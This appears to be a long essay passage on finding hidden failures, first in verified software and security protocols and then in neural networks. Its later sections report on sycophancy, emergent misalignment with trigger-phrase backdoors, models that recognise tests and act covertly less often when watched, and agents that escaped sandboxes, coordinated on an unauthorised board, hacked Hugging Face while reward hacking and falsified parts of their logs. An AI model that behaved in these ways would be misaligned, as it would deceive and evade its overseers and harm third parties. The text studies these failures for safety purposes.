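In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The result still depends on the specification, the checker, and a mathematical model of the operating system and processor.

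Model checking is a related technique that needs less human effort. An engineer writes a simplified model of a design, and a program explores every state the model can reach, looking for one that breaks the specification. The number of states grows rapidly as components are added. Five machines that can each be in 100 states have 10 billion combinations, and ten have 100 billion billion. Engineers often check a small version of the system and assume that a larger one behaves the same way.

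### Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that two computers could use to confirm each other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Alice but only Alice can decrypt it. If both sides already have each other's public keys, the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted for Bob.
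2. Bob sends back Alice's number and a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number, so she concludes that the reply came from him. Bob reasons the same way about his own number.

Other researchers studied the protocol closely. Denning and Sacco warned in 1981 that the public keys might be out of date, and a 1989 paper on a logic of authentication suggested that the two numbers could serve as shared secrets in later messages. Then Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how a dishonest user, here called Ivan, could pose as Alice:

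1. Alice starts an ordinary session with Ivan by sending him her name and number, encrypted for him.
2. Ivan decrypts the message, encrypts its contents for Bob and sends them on. Bob thinks that Alice is contacting him.
3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Ivan intercepts the reply and can't read it, so he forwards it to Alice.
4. Alice expects a message of exactly this form from Ivan. She decrypts it and sends the second number, which is Bob's, to Ivan.
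5. Ivan sends Bob's number to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice.

If Bob is a bank, Ivan can use the two numbers to authenticate an order to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Lowe fixed the protocol by having Bob add his name to the second message. Alice, expecting Ivan's name, would see Bob's and stop.

The attack breaks no encryption, and Alice and Bob both follow the rules. It needs two simultaneous sessions and a dishonest legitimate user, so it is easy to miss when checking one session at a time. A model checker tries such combinations automatically. In a second paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe used a model checker called FDR to find the attack, and then to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system. He also proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size, which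 removed the usual doubt that a larger system might still be open to attack.

### Rare design errors at Amazon

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes similar discoveries in commercial software. DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon launched in January 2012, keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Amazon's engineers had reviewed its design and code, written informal proofs, run long stress tests, and tested it on a simulated network that lost, repeated and reordered messages. One of them then learned a specification language called TLA+ and wrote a model of the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps.

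Random testing would be very unlikely to reproduce it. Even if only two things could happen at each step, a test would follow one particular 35-step path about once in 34 billion attempts. Such odds offer little protection in use, though, because Amazon's storage service S3 was already handling 1.1 million requests a second, or 34 billion in less than nine hours.

In another case, several reviews missed a flaw that appeared only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling the algorithm, and the model checker then found the flaw in seconds. His colleagues had already designed and reviewed a repair, but the checker showed that the same problem could still occur in another way.

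Amazon's engineers used TLA+ to write down what must go right in a system, for example that it never loses data it has accepted for storage. They also listed the events that could disturb the system, such as disk errors and crashes, and the checker tried the combinations. Designers usually ask what might go wrong instead, and they stop well before the rarest combinations. Model checking is well suited to finding unanticipated failures because engineers only have to think of the events that lead to a failure, not the failure itself.

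Formal verification still has limits. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no practical way to predict self-reinforcing slowdowns, in which a brief delay makes customers' computers repeat their requests and the extra load causes more delay. They also admitted that they did not know whether the final code matched the verified design. In 2026, Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* described flaws in programs based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Antithesis sells testing software, so it has an interest in such findings, but Newcombe and colleagues had already acknowledged that code might not match a verified design.

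### Random tests of verified software

A proof can also cover the code itself, and two groups of researchers have tested how much difference that makes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) studied compilers, which translate a programmer's code into processor instructions. They built a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs, translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs.

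One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developer had proved that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith exposed eight bugs that made CompCert generate faulty code, all outside the proof. Six were in the unverified front end, which reads the original program. One of them made CompCert evaluate −1 as greater than 1, presumably because it treated −1 as a huge positive number. The other two came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert tried to put the number −44,432 into a field that holds only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model omitted this limit on the assumption that the next tool in the chain would catch any number that did not fit, which it did in this case.

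CompCert's developer then extended the verified part. Yang and colleagues tested the early 2011 version for about six years of processor time and found no case in which it generated wrong code. They also found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation stages, whereas at least 49 of the 79 bugs reported in GCC, a leading compiler, were in those stages. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC, so less can go wrong, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Csmith found wrong code even in TCC, a very small compiler that does little optimisation.

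Csmith's programs contained no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the six years of testing provided no evidence about how CompCert handles them, whereas a proof does not depend on which examples a tester generates.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs by reading code and testing:

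| Location of the bug | CompCert | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verified optimisations or protocols | 0 | 0 |
| Specification or model | 2 | 2 |
| Unverified code and its interface with the proof | 6 | 11 |
| Verification tools | none reported | 3 |

(The CompCert column leaves out a handful of crashes.)

Many of the 11 interface bugs came from ordinary mistakes about networks and disks. Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as a whole request, so it crashed when only part of one had arrived. It also erased the old snapshot of its data before saving the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another bug appeared in code generated from the verified program. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, listing what it had missed used up the server's memory and crashed it. The proof covered the contents of the list but not the memory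 needed to make it.

To test IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests. It still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not require duplicates to be discarded. But a duplicate request could make a customer's payment go through twice, which the customer would probably consider an error. Two of the bugs in the verification tools were more worrying, because they could lead a tool to accept an incorrect program.

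Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols of three research prototypes and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the one for CompCert.

### Key reinstallation in Wi-Fi, 2017

Most Wi-Fi networks have used a security protocol called WPA2. When a device joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, known as a handshake, to agree on a secret key. They then encrypt each message with the key and a counter whose value must never repeat while the key stays the same.

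To see why, suppose that the key and the counter together generate a string of bits s. The device combines s with a message m₁ to get the encrypted message c₁ = m₁ ⊕ s, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If it encrypts a second message m₂ with the same counter value, c₂ = m₂ ⊕ s. An eavesdropper can combine the two:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The secret bits cancel out. Anyone who knows or can guess one of the messages can now read the other.

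Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, recount that researchers published proof sketches for the handshake in 2005 and judged it secure. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how an attacker positioned between the device and the router could force the counter to repeat:

1. The router sends the third message of the handshake.
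2. The device installs the key, sets its counter to 0 and replies with the fourth message.
3. The attacker blocks the reply, and the device begins to send encrypted data.
4. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
5. The device installs the same key again, resets the counter to 0 and encrypts new data with values it has already used.

Vanhoef's 2017 conference slides list two earlier proofs, one that the handshake keeps the key secret and one that the encryption method is secure. The attack contradicts neither proof, because the attacker never learns the key and the encryption is secure as long as the counter doesn't repeat. Cryptographers knew that repetition was dangerous, but nobody had proved that the handshake prevented it.

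Informal reasoning about the repair also failed. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new versions of the attack that defeated both the countermeasure they had first suggested and the one in the revised standard. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. They had to include features of the standard, which is more than 3,000 pages long, that seem unrelated to security, such as a power-saving mode, and drop the usual assumption that encryption is perfect. The attacks appeared in the model without the countermeasures, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secret with certain countermeasures added. As with the blood tests for TGN1412, they built the model knowing which danger it had to reproduce, but their proof also rules out a much larger class of attacks than those already known.

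### Spectre, 2018

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by predicting what a program will do next. For example, a program may check that a position lies inside a list before it reads the entry there. The processor may predict that the check will succeed and read the entry before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but data it fetched along the way can remain in the cache, a small, fast memory, and later reads of that data take less time. An attacker who supplies a position outside the list and then times later reads can work out secret data that the program was not supposed to read.

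A proof that this program never reads outside the list could still be correct. Such proofs generally use a model in which each instruction only changes the contents of memory, so the model includes neither the guess nor the cache. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had said that their proofs did not cover leaks through timing.

Cryptographers already understood the general danger, just as specialists in a field close to bridge engineering understood flutter before Tacoma Narrows. In 1996 Paul Kocher, later one of Spectre's discoverers, showed that the time a computer takes to encrypt data can reveal the secret key. By 2007 other cryptographers had recovered keys by exploiting the processor's guesses about which branch a program would take. Spectre was new in using wrong guesses to read data outside a program's permitted bounds.

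### Proofs written by AI

For decades, formal verification was rare because it took so much work. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proofs and supporting material come to some 200,000 lines, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026). The kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, and updating the proofs for one new feature took about another year. More automatic tools can be fragile. Amazon's engineers found that code they had already verified with Dafny, one such tool, could fail verification after a small, apparently unrelated edit.

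Donaldson turned to fuzzing after 12 years in the field, because it found bugs in very large programs that formal methods could not handle. He now thinks the language models of late 2025 are much better at writing proofs than earlier ones. Writing proofs is a good task for unreliable models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks.

Lim and colleagues describe the largest such effort so far, OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and the company Theorem. An AI agent takes the harnesses that programmers wrote for fuzzing and tries to prove that each one never crashes. When the agent finds a real flaw, it repairs the library and proves the new version correct. Across 239 harnesses in 123 libraries, OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. A typical proof runs to about 600,000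 lines, but people have little need to read it. They do need to check the repairs, because an agent could make the proof trivial by rewriting a library to do nothing. The developers therefore penalise changes to the code and audit all of them.

The proofs apply to versions of the libraries compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few personal computers use, and they assume that the formal model of RISC-V is accurate. The harnesses limit the proofs more. The library at the start of this section would pass, because its harness reads only once. Lim and colleagues conclude that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. They propose harnesses that can make any permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proving that these harnesses never crash is harder, and they have left that as a challenge to others.

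Lim and colleagues made up their example to support their own proposal, so it does not show how often real libraries have this problem. But the two OpenSSL flaws went undetected for decades because no working harness reached them, so what a harness leaves out can matter.

### Testing what a proof assumes

Testers have also fuzzed the verification tools. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) reports crashes in the verifier VerCors and bugs in the front ends of three others, including Dafny. A crash mostly wastes time, whereas a flaw that made a tool accept a false proof could go unnoticed. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker, meant for use inside an operating system, that its developers have verified. They also fuzzed it alongside an existing checker and confirmed five bugs in the older one, two of which no other method had revealed. They write that fuzzing cannot add to a proof but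 does test what the proof relies on.

Proof has removed whole classes of known error that no amount of testing could have ruled out, such as faulty optimisations in CompCert and protocol mistakes in the distributed systems. But a longer proof would not have revealed that networks deliver requests in pieces, because every step relied on the assumption that requests arrive whole. A test on a real network can reveal the splitting even if the tester has never thought about it.

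Proof also gives testers a much smaller area to search. In the distributed systems, the bugs were in the specifications, the tools and the few hundred lines of code that connected the verified parts to everything else. The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for just those places automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Tests of this kind would not have found Spectre, because a program under attack still gives the right answers. Finding the flaw required someone to think of timing the program.

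## How unexpected neural network failures came to light, from 2013

A proof or a fuzzer requires a statement of what a program should do, even if only that it must not crash. Developers of a neural network rarely have a complete statement, because they do not write the network's behaviour themselves.

What they write is a procedure for training it. A network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function L measures how far the output is from the wanted answer, and a method called backpropagation works out how L would change if each weight w changed slightly. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

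w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step, and the computer repeats the process over a huge number of examples. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. They then usually train it on sample answers and finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The developers choose the examples and the scores, but the resulting behaviour is stored in the weights. They cannot read it directly there, so they have to find out what the network does with inputs that training did not cover.

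### Adversarial examples, 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying how networks represent images. They began by looking at which pictures most strongly activated individual units inside a network. Then they examined what happened very close to a picture that the network classified correctly. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for a small change r that minimised

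c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network comes closer to giving the wrong label. The search found a small change that produced the wrong label for every image tested. In one set of photographs, changes too slight for a person to notice made the network label every image an ostrich.

Random testing would have missed this weakness. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after researchers added so much random noise that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of these changes also caused errors in networks they were not designed for. Changes designed for one small network made another misclassify about 20% of the digits, while stronger random noise caused no errors in either.

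A deliberate test therefore gave the first sign of the failure, although the test used the network's internal calculations to choose each change. Spam-filter researchers had been working on a related theory since about 2004, studying how a sender could alter a message just enough to get it through, but few people working on image recognition expected such tiny changes to matter.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of improbable images that random sampling rarely reaches. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed almost the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear sums. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of typical size m. Changing every pixel by a small amount ε, always in the direction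 that raises the score, adds

εmn

If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical effect is only εm√n. The deliberate change has an effect √n times larger, which is 28 times for a digit with 784 pixels and nearly 400 times for a colour photograph with 150,000 values. This explains why random noise is a poor test. This analysis also led to a much faster way of generating adversarial examples. But later researchers built linear classifiers that resist small changes, so linearity can't be the whole explanation.

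In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the networks were responding to real patterns that people can't see. They altered pictures imperceptibly until a network gave a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set looked like dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new network classified unaltered pictures far better than chance, so the changes must have contained patterns that really do go with each label. This also helps explain why the same change fools different networks, since each can learn the same patterns from the data. The three explanations overlap, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes.

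Defences have improved slowly. The most reliable is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training set. By 2024, the best networks on a standard benchmark of small photographs misclassified about 6% of the images under normal conditions, but still misclassified about a quarter when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3%. Many other defences failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke or weakened seven of nine recent defences. In October 2025, another group that included Carlini attacked 12 published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

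### Glitch tokens, 2023

A language model receives text as pieces called tokens, rather than letter by letter. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text, and the model has a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. The tokenizer's builders create its vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. A string that is common enough in that sample gets its own token.

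In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow (now Cooper) and Matthew Watkins were grouping the token vectors of OpenAI's GPT models by similarity when they noticed some very odd tokens near the centre of the set. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a frequent Reddit poster. When they asked a model to repeat these tokens, it evaded the request, produced unrelated words or insulted them. They called this a "previously undocumented failure mode" in the abstract of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give varying answers at a setting that should always produce the same one.

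The usual cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. If a username is common in the first but almost absent from the second, the model learns hardly anything about its token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used this mechanism to predict which tokens a model had barely learned. In many models, each training step shrinks the weights slightly, while the examples push the useful ones back up. A token that never appears gets no such push, so its input vector shrinks towards zero. As a made-up example, if each step removed one part in 100,000 of the vector's length, only about 5% would remain after 300,000 steps. Some models use the same vectors for input and output. For these, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each vector's direction matched those of tokens known to be unused, instead of measuring its length.

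They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training data are public. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 that the model could hardly be made to repeat. Testing only the 993 tokens whose weights looked most suspicious found 175 of those 191, whereas a random sample of 993 would have found about four. A comparison between models also supports the mechanism. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same text, had only ten confirmed cases. OLMo, which used that tokenizer but was trained on different text, had far more.

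In this case, the researchers did look inside the model before they found the failure. The strings are so rare that ordinary users would seldom type them, and a tester would have had no reason to try them. But the inspection showed only that certain vectors were unusual, and the researchers had to prompt the model to discover that it misbehaved. They also needed very little understanding of how the model computes its answers, since the vectors are stored in a table that the model uses in its first step. A harmful tendency spread across billions of weights would be much harder to spot.

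Researchers already knew in 2021 that training pushes the output vectors of unused tokens in a common direction, so someone could have predicted the problem. Developers have fixed particular errors but have not eliminated the problem. Google's Gemma team corrected a tokenizer error that Land and Bartolo reported, but Land and Bartolo also found that between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained in most models they examined. Researchers were still working on repairs in October 2026. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the troublesome strings into other tokens, which avoids retraining the model.

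### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

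OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

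OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements despite the experts' unease. By Sunday 27 April, feedback from users had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

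The trial with users probably had the same weakness. It measured whether people liked the model's answers, and flattery can make them like an answer more. A larger trial would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing that some of it came from flattery. At Fukushima, too, the designers and the regulators who checked their work had relied on the same mistaken estimate.

Researchers had published measurements of sycophancy in language models since 2022, and OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. But the staff had no test that could quantify an expert's unease, much as Boisjoly could not quantify his concern the night before Challenger's launch. It is not clear that the testers' doubts should have stopped the release. OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that later proved harmless, and some of them were concerned about tone and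 style rather than sycophancy. Still, a delay of a few days to look into those doubts would have done little harm, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

### Emergent misalignment, 2025

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a narrow task. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a very narrow task could change a model's behaviour in almost every area. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

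They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, the researchers classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, for example those recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to how widespread the change was.

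Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code after the researchers rewrote the requests to explain that the code was for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the failure. The original model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant harms the person it is helping without telling them.

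The group made the discovery by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, when they noticed that a model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned with human values. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, which the researchers found highly surprising. Few of the historical cases have such direct evidence that specialists did not expect the result.

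A routine safety test could easily have missed the change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), summarising the work that followed, notes that such a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. In another of Betley's experiments, a model was trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who left it out would have seen nothing unusual.

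Later studies showed that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports had the same effect as insecure code in several families of models. Researchers could produce the effect with a very small change to the weights, using a rank-1 adapter, which changes one table of weights by adding a second table built from two lists of numbers.

In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature had become much more active after the bad fine-tuning. It normally responded to passages in the voice of morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers and weakening it in a misaligned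 model reduced them, which is much better evidence that the feature was a cause than a correlation would have been.

The feature also worked as a detector. In some models trained on a mixture of good and bad answers, its activity had risen even though the usual questions had not yet drawn any misaligned replies. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

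Researchers thus applied interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts represent and compute, after the discovery. Betley and colleagues noticed the behaviour by questioning a model, and others then found the feature because they knew what behaviour to explain. Researchers screening new drugs for hERG are in a similar position. They can catch further cases of a known mechanism, but their success is little evidence of how well the same tools would find a different mechanism.

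### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, in environments meant to be isolated from the internet and each other. Some agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research.

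OpenAI had unintentionally set some of the agents tasks that seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

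Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI had demonstrated it about ten years earlier with a program that collected points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Escape from a test environment also had a precedent. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had paused internal use of a long-running model after it got around restrictions and published its results on a public website. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that existing tests had missed such behaviour. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the industry had been forecasting attacks by autonomous agents. However, people had not prepared for hundreds of separate agents, each with its own task, joining in one attack.

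OpenAI's technical report, published in August, lists several occasions on which someone noticed part of the problem:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and other cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a security test and decided that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after a shared service had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They closed the known gaps, and testing resumed on 7 July.
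- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that its own monitoring had caught an intrusion by AI agents. It did not know whose they were.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day the two companies compared what they had found and established the connection.

The first signal came from OpenAI's own training runs, weeks before the attack. To understand it, someone had to connect the messages, the internet access and the agents' persistence, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not see why the message board mattered. As at Three Mile Island, a warning had not reached the people who needed it. The July responders treated the episode mainly as a set of security holes, and closing them did not change the models' tendency to look for others.

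OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals. When it reread old training records, it also found that cheating had become more common during training and had sometimes been rewarded. This is partly hindsight, since a company running huge numbers of agents must see many odd actions that lead nowhere. But by 5 July it had evidence that agents had taken over a working service, which is hard to dismiss as routine.

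It is unclear how far the behaviour would carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In a later test, it found that adding the software and instructions used in ChatGPT reduced attempts to break into its infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI designed that test after the incident, so it may not cover new kinds of failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

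METR's investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. The falsifications they found were small, but testers can't count failures properly if the system they are testing can edit the log.

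### What the cases have in common

| Case | First signal | Relevant theory beforehand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Deliberate search | Work on evading spam filters | Partial defences |
| Glitch tokens | Inspection of token vectors | Research on vectors of unused tokens | Detection tools and some repairs |
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers' unease | Research on sycophancy | Release, then withdrawal within days |
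| Emergent misalignment | Experiment with another purpose | Little that predicted it | Explanation and detection methods |
| Hugging Face incident | Observations during training | Research on reward hacking | Partial fixes, then a shutdown |

In each case, training had either rewarded the wrong behaviour or left the network's behaviour undetermined. Training did not penalise the early image networks for errors on slightly altered pictures, or teach the GPT models how to respond to certain usernames. It rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing people and sometimes rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating. Betley's examples specified how to answer requests for code but not what else the model should learn from them. The developers' usual tests mostly had the same gaps, so a network could do well on them and still fail.

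Inspecting a network's internals gave the first sign of failure in only one of the five cases. These cases are not a random sample of unexpected failures in neural networks. All five are well documented, and glitch tokens are well known partly because of the unusual way they came to light. Other failures may never be published, because a developer who notices a bad tendency halfway through training can change the data. Even in a random sample, one case in five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the true share of failures first found by inspection. To calculate a rate, researchers would need a list of every network trained and every surprise found in it, and nobody has one comparable to the FDA's list of approved drugs.

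## Which engineering lessons carry over to neural networks

Engineers learned to test an object like the one they would put into service, to distrust a record without failures if it came from a small sample, to change successful designs slowly, and to avoid systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can understand. All four lessons apply to neural networks, though some are harder to follow with a network than with a bridge or an aircraft, and others are easier.

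### Tests that a model can recognise

The Comet's test section misled de Havilland because earlier overloads had strengthened it. AI developers can avoid this problem because running a finished model does not change its weights, and every trial can start from an exact copy. But a model can behave differently in a test than in use if the test contains clues that it is a test, whereas aluminium cracks the same way on a rig as in the air if the loads and surroundings are the same.

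Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the standard emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Measurements on the road revealed this, and in 2015 US regulators announced that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model can learn to tell tests and artificial tasks from real requests without anyone programming it to, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests and developers train it partly on such tasks.

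In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 transcripts, a mix of both, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

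In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported evidence that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that the user needs. The training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers varied whether the reasoning treated the situation as a test, the model acted covertly less often if it did and more often if it did not. They could not rule out that recognising tests accounted for part of the improvement.

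Clues that a model is being tested may also affect its behaviour without being mentioned in its output, so some researchers alter the network itself. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card (its published test report) in September 2025. In about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model had generated a remark that it might be in a test. When the researchers suppressed internal signals associated with artificial-looking scenarios, misbehaviour became more common in some tests. Suppressing signals can disrupt a network in unrelated ways, so such a result is convincing only if suppressing other signals has less effect.

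If a model can recognise tests, testers may greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose that it misbehaves in 1% of the risky situations it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. If it recognises all of them, testers will find no misbehaviour even in a million tests. Running more tests, the usual remedy for a small sample, doesn't correct the error in either case.

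On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI tells developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set a level of recognition at which further work must stop. That is sensible, but developers should not try to stay below that level by training models to stop mentioning tests, because a model could learn not to mention a test and still behave differently during it.

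### Rare failures among a billion users

Even a test that no model could recognise would usually be too small to rule out rare failures. If a developer tries 1,000 queries and gets no harmful answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a billion weekly users who each sent one similar query would get 3 million harmful answers a week.

To lower the bound to one failure a week, the developer would need 3 billion failure-free tests, as many queries as the service handles in three weeks. A large company might be able to run that many tests, whereas no airline could test for 340,000 years. But the test queries would have to match what users will send, and an automatic judge would have to check 3 billion answers and miss almost no failures.

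In practice, evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from each one. A language model's answers vary because software picks each token at random, using probabilities that the network calculates. A query that looks safe might therefore produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful answer gives the chance of that answer, so the researchers do not have to wait for it to appear. Their method has four steps:

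1. For each test query, calculate p, the chance of the harmful answer.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries above ψ) = b − aψ.
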